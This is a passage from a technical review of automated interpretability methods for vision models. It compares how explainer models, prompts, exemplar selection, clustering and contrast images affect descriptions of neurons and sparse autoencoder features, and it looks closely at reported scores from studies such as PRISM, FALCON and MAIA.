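Many descriptions could still be roughly right with an IoU of 0.20, because a description that is too broad also scores low. If a feature responds to the wheels of a car, and the wheels make up a quarter of the car's area, the description "car" names the right object but has an IoU of only 0.25. The 0.20 is slightly inflated, though, because Zhang and colleagues computed it on the same five images that the explainer received.

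The low IoU for colours may come partly from the scoring. Segmentation systems of this kind mainly detect objects, so they may not reliably mark everything that is "red". The CLIP score for colours is also only 0.7 points above its baseline, perhaps because most random photographs contain some of any common colour. Materials such as wood often fill large continuous areas, which are easier to mark. There were probably few material features, since the margin of error on their random IoU was 16 times that for objects.

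Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and two experts whether the descriptions were consistent with the active regions. GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600 descriptions. The experts each checked 60 and accepted 75%. This 14-point gap is larger than the experts' margin of error of about 11 points, so GPT-4o was probably more lenient. For materials, GPT-4o accepted 100% and the experts 95%, but the experts accepted only 60% in two of the other categories. The test was also easy to pass, because "animals" is consistent with a picture of a dog's nose even if the feature responds only to noses.

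### When the explainer finds nothing in common

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,000 features received a description. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) reran the method on the first 5,000 features with the same explainer, and only 1,391 (28%) received a description. If the original run was similar, its average scores cover about a quarter of the sample.

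Many of the descriptions are probably missing because the layer also processes text, and some of its features respond mainly to words. When Lanza and colleagues showed the explainer the text that activated each feature as well as the images, they classified 2,291 of the 5,000 features as textual.

They also tried to improve the visual descriptions. They thought black masks removed too much context, so they supplemented the masked images with the question and answer that accompany each one in the dataset. This version described fewer features from their images: 470 visual features and 132 whose visual and textual descriptions matched, which they call multimodal.

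CLIP was used to check how well the descriptions matched the images, by comparing each feature's images with all the descriptions from the same method. With the added text, the feature's own description ranked first for 45% of features and in the top five for 79%. Without it, the figures were 15% and 31%.

This improvement is less impressive than it looks. The original method produced more than twice as many descriptions, so each one had more competitors. It gave about 430 features a description in the top five (31% of 1,391), while the new version gave about 475 (79% of 602), or about 370 if the 132 multimodal features don't count. The new version therefore seems to produce roughly as many well-matched descriptions and far fewer poor ones. That still helps anyone who has to read them, but much of the gain may come from leaving out difficult features.

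The added text could also introduce contextual bias. If the question is about a kayaker, the explainer may write "kayaking" for a feature that responds to white foam. Lanza and colleagues tell the explainer to consider the text only "marginally", but they don't test whether it follows the instruction.

Whether a feature gets a description also depends on the probe dataset. Among the first 1,000 features, 85 were classified as visual with the main dataset and 57 with images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. An answer of "no common pattern" may mean that the unit responds to several things or to text, that the dataset has no good examples, or that the explainer failed to recognise the fragments.

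The fragments may be misleading. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether features for recognisable objects are most active on those objects. The most active patch was inside the box around the object 92.7% of the time in a vision-language model with a DINOv2 image encoder, but only 20.1% of the time with a CLIP encoder. LLaVA models use CLIP encoders, so blacking out inactive patches could sometimes hide the object and leave a piece of background. But Kravets and colleagues used a different language model and an autoencoder trained on text, so the problem may be smaller for the features that Zhang and colleagues described.

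### GPT-4o and the neurons of LLaVA

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to ordinary neurons instead of dictionary features in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They ran 23,000 image-text pairs through LLaVA 1.5 7B and sorted its 352,256 neurons by whether image patches, words or both activated them in each neuron's top 50 pairs. About 5.4% had a probability above 80% of being visual neurons.

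Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the explainer. For words, they could list each word with its activation from 0 to 10. They tried to do the same for images by turning each patch into a numerical code, but GPT-4o would have needed far more examples to learn what the codes meant. So they gave it five images in which a patch is more visible the more strongly the neuron responds to it. Unlike the black masks that Zhang and colleagues use, this fading also shows differences in activation between the visible patches.

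Xu and colleagues tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on other images. GPT-4o could interpret the images but couldn't locate objects precisely enough to predict activations for individual patches, so they used a segmentation model, Grounded SAM 2, to mark the described object. They predicted an activation of 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, and scored the description by the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Each description was based on the images ranked 1st, 5th, 9th, 13th and 17th by activation and tested on those ranked 3rd, 7th, 11th, 15th and 19th. The table gives average scores for 800 neurons of each type, including multimodal neurons, which respond to both images and words.

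| Neurons | Description from top images | Description from random images |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

For visual neurons, using the top images hardly helped. Some descriptions worked well, such as one about trains that scored 0.74 and 0.67 on two images, but the average was low.

GPT-4o may have learned something about the neuron even from the random images, if Xu and colleagues faded those according to the neuron's activations too. Vague descriptions may also score fairly well for many neurons. If a neuron tends to respond to whatever is in the foreground, the description "people" will often mark roughly the right area. Shuffling the descriptions between neurons would show how much of the 0.160 is specific to each neuron, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

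The all-or-nothing prediction also limits the score. Suppose an object covers 20% of an image and the neuron is equally active across a quarter of the object and nowhere else. A description that names the object then has a correlation of only 0.46.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* avoids the segmentation model. Its method already has a caption for every grid cell, so a language model can predict each cell's activation from text alone. The test uses five top images and five random ones. The random images make the test stricter, because a description that is too broad will lead the language model to predict activations where there are none.

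### What the prompts ask for

The prompts differ in ways that could easily change the descriptions.

| | What the explainer learns about the marking | Level of abstraction | Length | May it decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Other areas are masked or dimmed | What is visible, without interpretation | Short phrase | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Activations run from 0 to 10; the fading has no explanation | What the neuron "is looking for" | One sentence | No |
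| Ferrando and colleagues, masks | Hidden patches make the image look pixelated | Visual or abstract, preferably general | One sentence | No |
| Lanza and colleagues | Only highlighted regions count | Mainly visual patterns | Short phrase | Yes |

Ferrando and colleagues tell the explainer to ignore the pixelated effect of the masks, which is sensible because black squares are the one thing all the masked images are certain to share. Xu and colleagues rely on eight worked examples to show what the fading means. The examples may also influence the wording of the descriptions, as "red-themed scenes" seems to have done in Describe-and-Dissect.

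**Level of abstraction.** Kravets and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell whether a feature that responds to dogs represents dogs in general, a particular breed or an action. The prompt can influence which level the explainer chooses. Ferrando and colleagues ask it to "favor a more general interpretation", which makes "dog" more likely than "terrier" when both fit. Zhang and colleagues ask for no interpretation, but one of their two examples of a suitable answer is "actions related to joy or happiness", and seeing joy in a smiling face is surely an interpretation.

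A short phrase is easier to score than a full sentence, but explainers don't always write one. In one example from the prompt that Zhang and colleagues use to shorten descriptions, the explainer takes four sentences to say that a feature responds to the letters "ORD". A full sentence can describe relations like "grass around animals", but it can also include irrelevant details.

**Fixed openings.** Ferrando and colleagues require the answer to start with "The highlighted element in the image is a". This discourages the explainer from describing the five images one by one. But the answer must then name a single thing that can follow the word "a", which suits birds better than redness or parallel lines. Xu and colleagues use the opening "the main thing this neuron does is find", which fits colours and patterns more easily. But it covers only the main thing, so the explainer may not mention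 a second meaning.

**Permission to decline.** Ferrando and colleagues inadvertently tested what can happen when a prompt doesn't offer this option. They gave Gemma 3 a blank white image and a similar prompt with the same opening. The versions with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters described a white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which they use as an explainer, described a stylised bird in flight. They suggest that the unnatural input may have caused this. Each model gave only one answer, so the test doesn't show how often larger models invent things, but it does show that an explainer can produce a specific description without evidence.

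Zhang and colleagues tell the explainer to decline if only a few scattered spots are visible. This could make it miss features for berries or distant birds, which naturally appear as scattered spots. It would be better for the explainer to report scattered regions separately from regions with nothing in common.

None of these four studies compares two prompt wordings on the same units with everything else unchanged. Lanza and colleagues changed the prompt and added text at the same time, so even their rerun doesn't show which change reduced the number of descriptions.

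### One grid or five separate images

Researchers can paste the exemplars into a single grid image or attach them separately. A grid uses fewer tokens and works with models that accept only one image. Dunlap and colleagues came closest to testing how well a grid works. They gave GPT-4V 40 pictures in one grid, and it did well on easy comparisons. They didn't give the model the same pictures separately, so the effect of the grid is unknown.

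Putting the images in a grid lowers the resolution of each one. Gemma 3's input is 896 pixels wide, so each exemplar in a three-column grid would be only about 299 pixels wide, and a visible patch of 14 × 14 pixels would shrink to less than 5 × 5. With four columns, it would shrink to 3.5 × 3.5. A dog's face might still be recognisable at that size, but if a feature is active on only a handful of patches, there would be almost nothing to recognise. A grid therefore works poorly for small masked regions, unless the model can process the picture at a higher resolution.

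Zhang et al., Xu et al., Ferrando et al. and Lanza et al. all use five images, and none reports testing other numbers or changing the order. Order could matter if the first image influences which features the explainer picks out in the others. Shuffling the images for a few hundred units and comparing the descriptions would test this with little compute. Because these models can give different answers to an identical prompt, the test would also need repeated runs in the original order for comparison.

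Choosing the five images differently may help more than rearranging them. Xu and colleagues choose five spread across the top 20, so near-duplicates are less likely than if they took the top five. The weaker images may also show that a description fits only the strongest ones.

### Which stage costs more

Ferrando and colleagues give formulas for the approximate number of arithmetic operations. In the first stage, the model under study processes the whole probe dataset, which takes

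2 · N · T · (P + P_SAE)

operations for N images with T tokens each. P is the number of parameters in the model, and P_SAE is the number in the encoder of the sparse autoencoder. In the second stage, the explainer describes each feature, which takes

2 · P_e · (T_prompt + k·T + T_answer)

operations per feature, where P_e is the explainer's number of parameters and k is the number of exemplars.

Suppose there are 8,192 features, 50,000 probe images with 4,096 tokens each, five exemplars per feature and an explainer with 27 billion parameters. Suppose the prompt and answer total 200 tokens. The vision encoder has 400 million parameters, and the autoencoder adds about 9 million.

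| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Probe dataset, vision encoder only | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Probe dataset, whole 27-billion-parameter model | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Descriptions of all 8,192 features | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ |

If only the vision encoder processes the probe dataset, writing the descriptions takes about 55 times as much compute as processing the dataset. If the whole model processes the dataset, that step takes about 20% more compute than writing the descriptions.

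Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the first stage takes most of the compute when the probe dataset is large. Their formula includes the compute for running the whole model, but the features they study are in the vision encoder, so the language model doesn't need to run. For a feature in the encoder's middle layer, the second half of the encoder doesn't need to run either. Counting the whole model makes more sense for features like those of Zhang and colleagues, which are in a late layer of the language model.

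Which stage takes more compute also depends on the number of features. If the first stage runs the whole model, the two stages take the same compute at about 10,000 features. If it runs only the encoder, they do at about 150. Someone describing every feature in a vision encoder can therefore save more compute on the explainer, for example by using fewer exemplars or a smaller model. Shrinking the probe dataset would save very little and could make the descriptions worse.

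The formula overstates the explainer's computation in one respect. It counts all 4,096 patches of each image as input to the language model, but Gemma 3 pools them into 256 tokens first. If we correct this and include running the encoder again on the masked exemplars, generating the descriptions takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, still almost five times as many as running the encoder on the probe dataset.

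### Medical scans and satellite images

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used the method on CT and MRI scans. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and BiomedParse, a model made for medical images. The explainer was MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model.

Wesp and colleagues use 909,873 two-dimensional slices from only 1,844 scans as probe images, or about 490 slices per scan. Neighbouring slices look almost the same, so the top five images for a feature could easily come from one patient. To avoid this, they take the top 20 images and select five that are as dissimilar as possible. This is a good idea for any dataset with near-duplicates, such as video frames.

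MedGemma also receives information about each scan, including its type, orientation and anatomy, and the patient's demographics. This helps with images that are hard to interpret from pixels alone, but MedGemma could copy a detail the records share even if the feature doesn't respond to it. For example, if all five patients happen to be elderly, the description may include "elderly patient".

Wesp and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving a separate run of MedGemma the same five images and asking it to pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, where guessing would give 20. These results are good, but they cover only the 100 features from each model that scored highest for responding to a consistent set of organs. The wrong descriptions also came from other random features, so many of them probably named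 a different part of the body. The test shows that the descriptions fit the images, but it can't detect a description that fits them for the wrong reason.

Satellite data can be even harder to show to an explainer. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studied models such as AlphaEarth, which summarises a year of optical and radar observations in one vector for each 10-metre pixel. A single pixel contains nothing recognisable, and an ordinary photograph of the area would leave out the radar signal and the changes over the year. Benson and colleagues do not consider automatic interpretation by language models an established method for this kind of data.

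Benson and colleagues instead compare each feature with existing maps of things like cropland, water and roads, sorted into 20 groups. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the features matched at most one group, and most matched none. A feature that matches no group may still have a clear meaning, such as fields that farmers flood in spring, but this method can name it only if someone has already mapped it.

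## Describing units that respond to several things

In Hernandez and colleagues' work, one unit responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. MILAN's description of the unit left out the cupcakes, so someone relying on it would have no reason to expect the unit to activate on images of cupcakes.

An explainer given mixed exemplars can go wrong by naming only one group or by using a phrase broad enough to cover everything, such as "patterned items". Such a phrase is rarely false, but it hardly helps to predict which images will activate the unit. Listing the groups is better, and "dog faces or cupcakes" is clearer than "dog faces and cupcakes", which could mean that the unit activates only when both are in one picture. An image generator given the version with "and" would probably draw a dog beside a cupcake.

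### Eleven dogs and four cupcakes

Suppose 11 of a unit's 15 exemplars show dog faces and 4 show cupcakes. The explainer can answer "dog faces" if it is prompted to describe what most of the images share, but prompting it to describe what all of them share encourages a vaguer answer, such as "small round things".

Many pipelines give the explainer only five images. If someone draws five of the 15 at random, the chance that all of them show dogs is

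C(11, 5) / C(15, 5) = 462 / 3,003 ≈ 15%.

Another 44% of draws contain exactly one cupcake, which an explainer could easily dismiss as an odd image.

Researchers usually take the five images with the highest activation instead, which makes cupcakes more likely to be left out if dogs activate the unit more strongly. In a simple model, the ranking is filled from the top, and each remaining dog image is some number of times as likely as each remaining cupcake image to come next.

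| Likelihood of each dog image relative to each cupcake image | Chance that the top five are all dogs |
|---|---|
| Equal | 15% |
| Twice | 36% |
| Three times | 49% |
| Ten times | 80% |

Repeating the procedure doesn't help either, because the top five images are the same every time. If the images were drawn at random instead, three separate draws would all miss the cupcakes only about 0.4% of the time.

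### Asking for several labels

The easiest remedy is to give each unit more than one description. Describe-and-Dissect already generates five candidates per unit, so Bai and colleagues tried keeping the best-scoring ones. If two descriptions had a CLIP similarity above 0.81, they kept only the higher-scoring one.

For a layer 2 unit in a ResNet-50, the labels covered polka dots and metal textures, and described the textures as mainly black and white. For a layer 3 unit, they covered interior elements, also described as mostly black and white. The color detail is useful, but for the layer 3 unit it describes the same pictures more fully and doesn't identify a second thing the unit responds to.

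The method is also unlikely to find the cupcakes. GPT-3.5 writes all five candidates to cover what most of the captions share, so a group that makes up four of 15 images may not appear in any of them.

The number of surviving labels also does not show how many meanings a unit has. Bai and colleagues compared different people's descriptions of the same unit, for 103 units whose annotations were relatively consistent, and found an average CLIP similarity of 0.79. This is below the cut-off, so two descriptions of the same thing could often survive as separate labels.

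A current vision-language model might do better if the prompt told it to sort the images into groups, name each group and list the images in it. Readers could then check the grouping. The prompt should also allow a single group as an answer.

### Clustering images by what activated the unit

Another option is to sort the images before the explainer receives them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) do this for three sizes of ResNet in *PURE*. They assume that a polysemantic unit gets its different meanings from different neurons in the layer below.

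They take the 100 images that activate unit k most. For each image, they estimate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed:

R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i.

Here A_i is the lower neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how strongly the unit's activation A_k depends on it. They then group the images by these contributions using k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters.

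For example, suppose a unit adds up the activations of a fur neuron and an icing neuron and ignores a table neuron.

| Image | Activations (fur, icing, table) | Contributions (fur, icing, table) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a table | 5, 0, 8 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Dog on grass | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Cupcake on a table | 0, 5, 8 | 0, 5, 0 |

Comparing activations puts the dog on the table closer to the cupcake (a distance of 7.1) than to the other dog (8), while comparing contributions makes the two dogs identical. Dreyer and colleagues found the same problem with activations in an earlier method that clusters them. One of their units responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its images had different activations partly because some contained boats or aeroplanes.

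The method split one unit into printed letters and orcas, and another into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Its clusters were better separated, as measured with CLIP, than clusters made from activations, and almost as well separated as clusters made directly from the cropped images with DINOv2. In ResNet-50, splitting made a large difference for only "a few hundred" of the layer's 2,048 units. A few units seemed to have three meanings, which two clusters could not separate properly.

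PURE produces groups of images, not text, so an explainer still has to describe each group as if it were a separate unit. If 27 of the top 100 images showed cupcakes, the explainer would get five good cupcake pictures instead of one or none. Dreyer and colleagues did not test whether grouping the images improves descriptions, but it should help whenever the second group is in the top 100.

Two newer vision methods also start from the strongest activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters image patches and assigns each cluster two concepts, but only from a fixed list. *DUNE* (2026) collects individual positions or patches instead of whole images, so a photograph of a dog beside a cupcake can contribute to both a dog group and a cupcake group.

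The parts of a unit may also respond to several things. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits each neuron's contribution by the attention head it passes through. For example, one part of a butterfly neuron responds to butterfly clothing. Many more parts than neurons have a narrow meaning, but some parts are still polysemantic.

K-means returns two clusters even when a unit has only one meaning, so researchers need to check that the split is real. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a score for this. Most of the units it identifies as separable have two or three clusters, and one splits about 54% to 44%. The measured difference in meaning between clusters depends partly on the choice of CLIP text encoder.

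### Five descriptions per unit in language models

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) both cluster the inputs that activate a unit and describe each cluster, but they tested their method only on language models. For each unit, they collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of activations and sort them into five clusters by their sentence embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts.

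PRISM always uses five clusters, which carries the same risk as asking for five concepts per voxel, but it partly addresses this by comparing the descriptions. If all five are about units of time, the unit probably has one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026), also for language models, uses a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

The table gives average AUROC, measured on generated text instead of generated images. The last column shows results for an earlier method that writes a single description. The earlier method used differs between models.

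| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, dictionary features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The comparison between 0.85 and 0.64 favors PRISM, because PRISM's score is for the best of five descriptions and the other method produces only one. When Kopf and colleagues took descriptions at random from other GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real descriptions scored clearly higher than that, so they do contain information about the neurons. But a polysemantic neuron should respond to all of its meanings, and PRISM's average description scored no better than the other method's single one.

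One possible reason is that the embeddings represent whole excerpts, while a neuron may respond to a single word in an excerpt. The clusters could then reflect the excerpts' topics, much as clusters of image activations can reflect boats and aeroplanes.

### Whether dictionary features are easier to describe

The third remedy is to describe dictionary features instead of neurons, which helps only if the features really have one meaning each.

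In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with 481 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first set. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Network and contrasting images | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
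| ResNet50, least-activating images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary elements did better in all three experiments, and people found them easier in deeper layers. The researchers obtained these elements with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used the factorisation to find ten directions in the layer's activations, and kept the direction that was most often strongest. This is closer to isolating a neuron's main meaning than to describing every feature in a large dictionary.

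People can also pass this kind of test by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the usual version of the test for ResNet-50 but replaced the top images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain little information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) reports a much larger difference. A unit's score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. In each of five CLIP layers, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best dictionary feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. In the last layer, about 90% of features scored higher than the neurons, even when there were no more features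 than neurons. Overall scores fell again in very large dictionaries.

When people were asked which of two sets of top images was more focused, they agreed with this score 79% of the time. But the weighting puts neurons at a disadvantage because they are somewhat active on most images. Suppose a neuron's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 1 on the 1% of images that show dogs and about 0.5 on everything else. Pairs of dog images would carry only 0.04% of the total weight, so the neuron would score about the same as a random set of images, even though the top images given to an explainer would all show dogs.

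The closest comparison for written descriptions combines two studies. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people described dictionary features from six vision transformers, and the researchers used the text model MPNet to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The typical similarity was 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the transformer. For the 103 ResNet-152 neurons that Bai and colleagues examined, the MPNet similarity between human descriptions was only 0.12.

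This large gap probably means that people find dictionary features easier to describe, though some of it must come from differences between the studies. The newer study used different networks, chose features that were important to predictions, and showed participants heatmaps and a synthetic image as well as photographs. Its participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy, since they were most confident about features from DINOv2, where they agreed with each other least.

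PRISM's results suggest the opposite. Its best descriptions scored 0.71 and 0.85 for neurons but only 0.54 and 0.57 for dictionary features. This comparison is weak because the neurons and features came from different models. The AUROC formula, as printed, also gives no credit for ties. Dictionary features are zero on most text, so ties should be common, which could explain why Gemma Scope's average was below 0.5.

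*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports low scores for dictionary features from 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. The average correlation between the activations predicted from a description and the real ones ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Training a sparse autoencoder therefore doesn't guarantee units that a short text can describe. The scores don't show that features are harder to describe than neurons, because the main experiments include no neurons and some errors may come from the captions.

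### Two meanings or one abstract meaning

Dreyer and colleagues found a ResNet-50 unit whose top images show dogs and toy windmills. CLIP separates these images into two clear clusters, but the unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which both dog ears and windmills have. A description like "dogs or toy windmills" would fit the top images but leave out this shared shape.

The dog-faces-and-cupcakes unit could be a similar case. A dog's eyes and nose are dark spots on a roundish, often pale brown shape, and so are the berries on some cupcakes. Researchers could test this by measuring the unit's activation on images for which the two explanations predict different results.

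| Test image | One meaning: dark spots on a round shape | Two meanings: dog faces, cupcakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pale ball with three dark spots | High | Low |
| Cupcake with plain white icing | Low | High |
| Dog's face with the eyes and nose covered | Low | Possibly high |

This only works if someone guesses the right shared property. If the spotted ball doesn't activate the unit, the unit may respond to two separate things, or to a shared property that nobody has thought of.

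The contributions that PURE calculates can help, because they don't require a guess. If the same lower neurons activate the unit for dogs and for cupcakes, a single abstract meaning is more likely, though those neurons may be polysemantic themselves. PURE could also split a unit that has only one meaning, such as a unit for dog heads that receives left-facing and right-facing heads from different neurons.

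When the tests don't settle the question, "dog faces or cupcakes" is the safer description, because it covers both groups without claiming that they share a property.

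## Choosing among candidate descriptions with evidence beyond the top images

Several descriptions can fit the same exemplars. Fifteen photographs of cattle at pasture are consistent with "grass", "animals", "farmland" and "grass around animals". To tell these apart, researchers need to see how the unit responds to other images, such as an empty lawn or a cow in a barn. They have collected such evidence by generating images from each candidate description, searching for real images that resemble the exemplars but leave the unit inactive, and letting an AI agent run experiments. For units inside a vision-language model, they can also activate the unit artificially and have the model describe the result.

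### Generating images from each candidate

In Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues generate five candidate descriptions for each unit. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to make ten pictures from each description, run all 50 through the network that contains the unit, and rank the pictures by the unit's mean activation. Pictures made from an accurate description should rank near the top.

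To score a candidate, they take its five best ranks, square them and average the squares. They then put the five candidates in order, with the lowest average first. The final score also depends on S, the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the unit's real top images:

score = (5 − place) × S.

With invented numbers for the two leading candidates, the calculation looks like this.

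| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Five best ranks out of 50 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| Mean of the squared ranks | 27.6 | 49.4 |
| Place | 1st | 2nd |
| 5 − place | 4 | 3 |
| Image similarity S | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Final score | 2.40 | **2.55** |

B wins, although A's pictures activate the unit more. The formula uses only the order of the candidates, so the multipliers would still be 4 and 3 if A's pictures had activated the unit ten times as strongly. The candidate in last place gets a multiplier of zero and can't win. The third-place candidate would need more than twice the first-place candidate's similarity to beat it, so the choice is usually between the top two.

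The similarity factor is hard to justify because it brings the top images back into a test that is supposed to go beyond them. Suppose a unit responds to branches, and its top images all contain birds too. If the candidate descriptions are "bare branches" and "birds on branches", the new pictures for the second will resemble the top images more closely because of the birds. The factor can then favor "birds on branches", even though the unit's responses to the new pictures could have shown that the birds were only context.

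Bai and colleagues found that the formula made little difference to human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, descriptions chosen with the full formula averaged 3.93, those chosen with the squared ranks alone 3.91, and those chosen with a plain average of all ten ranks 3.95. The 276 evaluations are too few to separate such close scores, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated rule.

The full selection step raised the average rating slightly compared with always taking the first candidate, from 3.84 to 3.97 across 200 units of a ResNet-50. The gain was largest in layer 3, from 4.00 to 4.24. There was no gain in layer 1, perhaps because the five candidates for a simple unit tend to be similar. In one of the better examples, selection replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings". Judging by the spread of ratings in the main study, the overall gain is only about one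 and a half to two standard errors, so it is probably real but not certain.

Human ratings may also be the wrong measure of this step. In their main study, Bai and colleagues showed raters the ten top images and asked whether each description fitted them. If they did the same here, a rater looking at ten birds would probably give "bare branches" a low rating, even if the generated pictures had shown that the unit ignores birds.

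As with AUROC, a picture generated from "birds" may include a branch, so the wrong candidate can activate the unit too. Bai and colleagues also consider whether synthetic pictures may be unlike anything in the network's training data. They argue that a description should hold for all inputs, so a unit described as "car" should respond to every kind of car. That standard is reasonable, but a unit's activation could still be low because the generator drew the concept badly.

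This step can only choose among the candidates it is given, so if none of the five mentions branches, the best-scoring one will still be wrong. The candidates can come from any source, and Bai and colleagues suggest using the step on the top few labels from MILAN or CLIP-Dissect. Lad and colleagues also generate pictures from text, but they use them to test one hypothesis per neuron instead of choosing among several.

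### Finding look-alikes that leave the unit inactive

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, which uses real photographs as a contrast. FALCON describes units in a network's final layer with a short list of words. For each cropped top image, it uses CLIP to find the five best-matching captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. It then splits these captions into words and scores each word by how well the captions containing it match the crops.

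It then looks for photographs that the network treats as similar to the exemplars in everything except the unit. Let h_i(x) be the activation of unit i on image x, and let h_rest(x) be the vector of all the other units' activations, after scaling the whole vector to length 1. If m is the average of h_rest over the top images, a contrast image has to satisfy

h_i(x) < ε and h_rest(x) · m ≥ 0.7,

where ε is the unit's average activation across the dataset. FALCON extracts words from the contrast images too and deletes any that appear in both lists.

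One unit's top images show komondors, large dogs with long white cords of hair. "White" scored highest at 0.37, followed by "dog" at 0.30, then "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The contrast images also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON removed both. This correction is useful because a method that reported only the highest-scoring word would have described the unit as "white".

But deleting a word goes too far when the concept must be present for the unit to respond but isn't enough on its own. The komondor unit may well respond only to dogs, though not to all dogs. With "dog" deleted, "komondor" still conveys that, but "shaggy" and "coat" alone could describe a rug. The description of the unit that responds to grass around animals would suffer more. Contrast images of empty lawns would remove "grass" and those of animals indoors would remove "animals", leaving nothing accurate.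 An explainer that received both the top images and the contrast images and wrote a new phrase, as in the VisDiff method, could keep both words and add the relation between them.

The contrast set can also be empty. Kalibhat and colleagues show a case in which no image met both conditions. When this happens, FALCON has no evidence for removing any candidate descriptions.

In a study of 115 units, raters saw the top images and the contrast images, and chose the label that best described the first group but not the second. They chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's description 13.5% and Network Dissection's label 0.1%. This is a good test because it penalises descriptions that are too broad. However, only FALCON had used the contrast images to write its label, which gave it some advantage. FALCON also provided several words, while Network Dissection provided one label. The study did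 not test FALCON without the contrast step, so it doesn't show how much that step contributes.

These results also apply to only a minority of units. Kalibhat and colleagues required more than ten strongly activating images per unit, which only about 20% of units had, and some of those had no apparent theme. The researchers found that considering units together could help. In a network trained with DINO, one unit responds to fly agaric mushrooms and corals, and another to rockets and morel mushrooms. The images that strongly activate both show only morels. This gives a clearer description of the pair but leaves open what either unit does alone.

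### Letting an agent run the experiments

FALCON depends on finding suitable photographs, and there may be none of, say, a horse with antelope horns. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that can generate such images. It is built around the vision-language model GPT-4V, which writes short Python programs that call a set of tools. One tool returns the unit's 15 top ImageNet images with their masks, one generates images from text, one edits an image according to an instruction, and another returns the unit's activation on any image.

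MAIA usually starts with the top images. It lists several hypotheses, writes an experiment to test them, receives the activations and revises the list. In one published run, it tested whether a unit responded to a bow tie on a child as well as on a pet. For the branch unit, it could generate a bird on a branch and then replace the bird with a leaf. If the activation stayed the same, there would be little reason to mention birds in the description. Edits are especially informative because they leave most of the picture unchanged, while two separately generated pictures can differ in many ways.

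The final description can therefore include concepts the agent ruled out and other concepts the unit responds to that the exemplars did not show. MAIA's instructions are to test both general and specific concepts, and to list every concept if the unit responds to more than one. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to MAIA's hypotheses.

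One instruction in the prompt seems to work against this by having MAIA update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in previous experiments. But the best evidence that a unit depends on grass is a fall in activation when sand replaces the grass. An agent that followed the instruction literally would disregard that result.

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 units from each of three networks. Human experts, using the same tools as MAIA, described a random quarter of the units. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should activate the unit if the description was accurate, and prompts for unrelated images. It then pooled each unit's prompts across all the methods and selected the seven that best fit each description and the seven that fit it least. Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a unit responds to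 trains and dogs but a description mentions only trains, a prompt about dogs may be among the seven that fit least, yet produce an image that activates the unit strongly.

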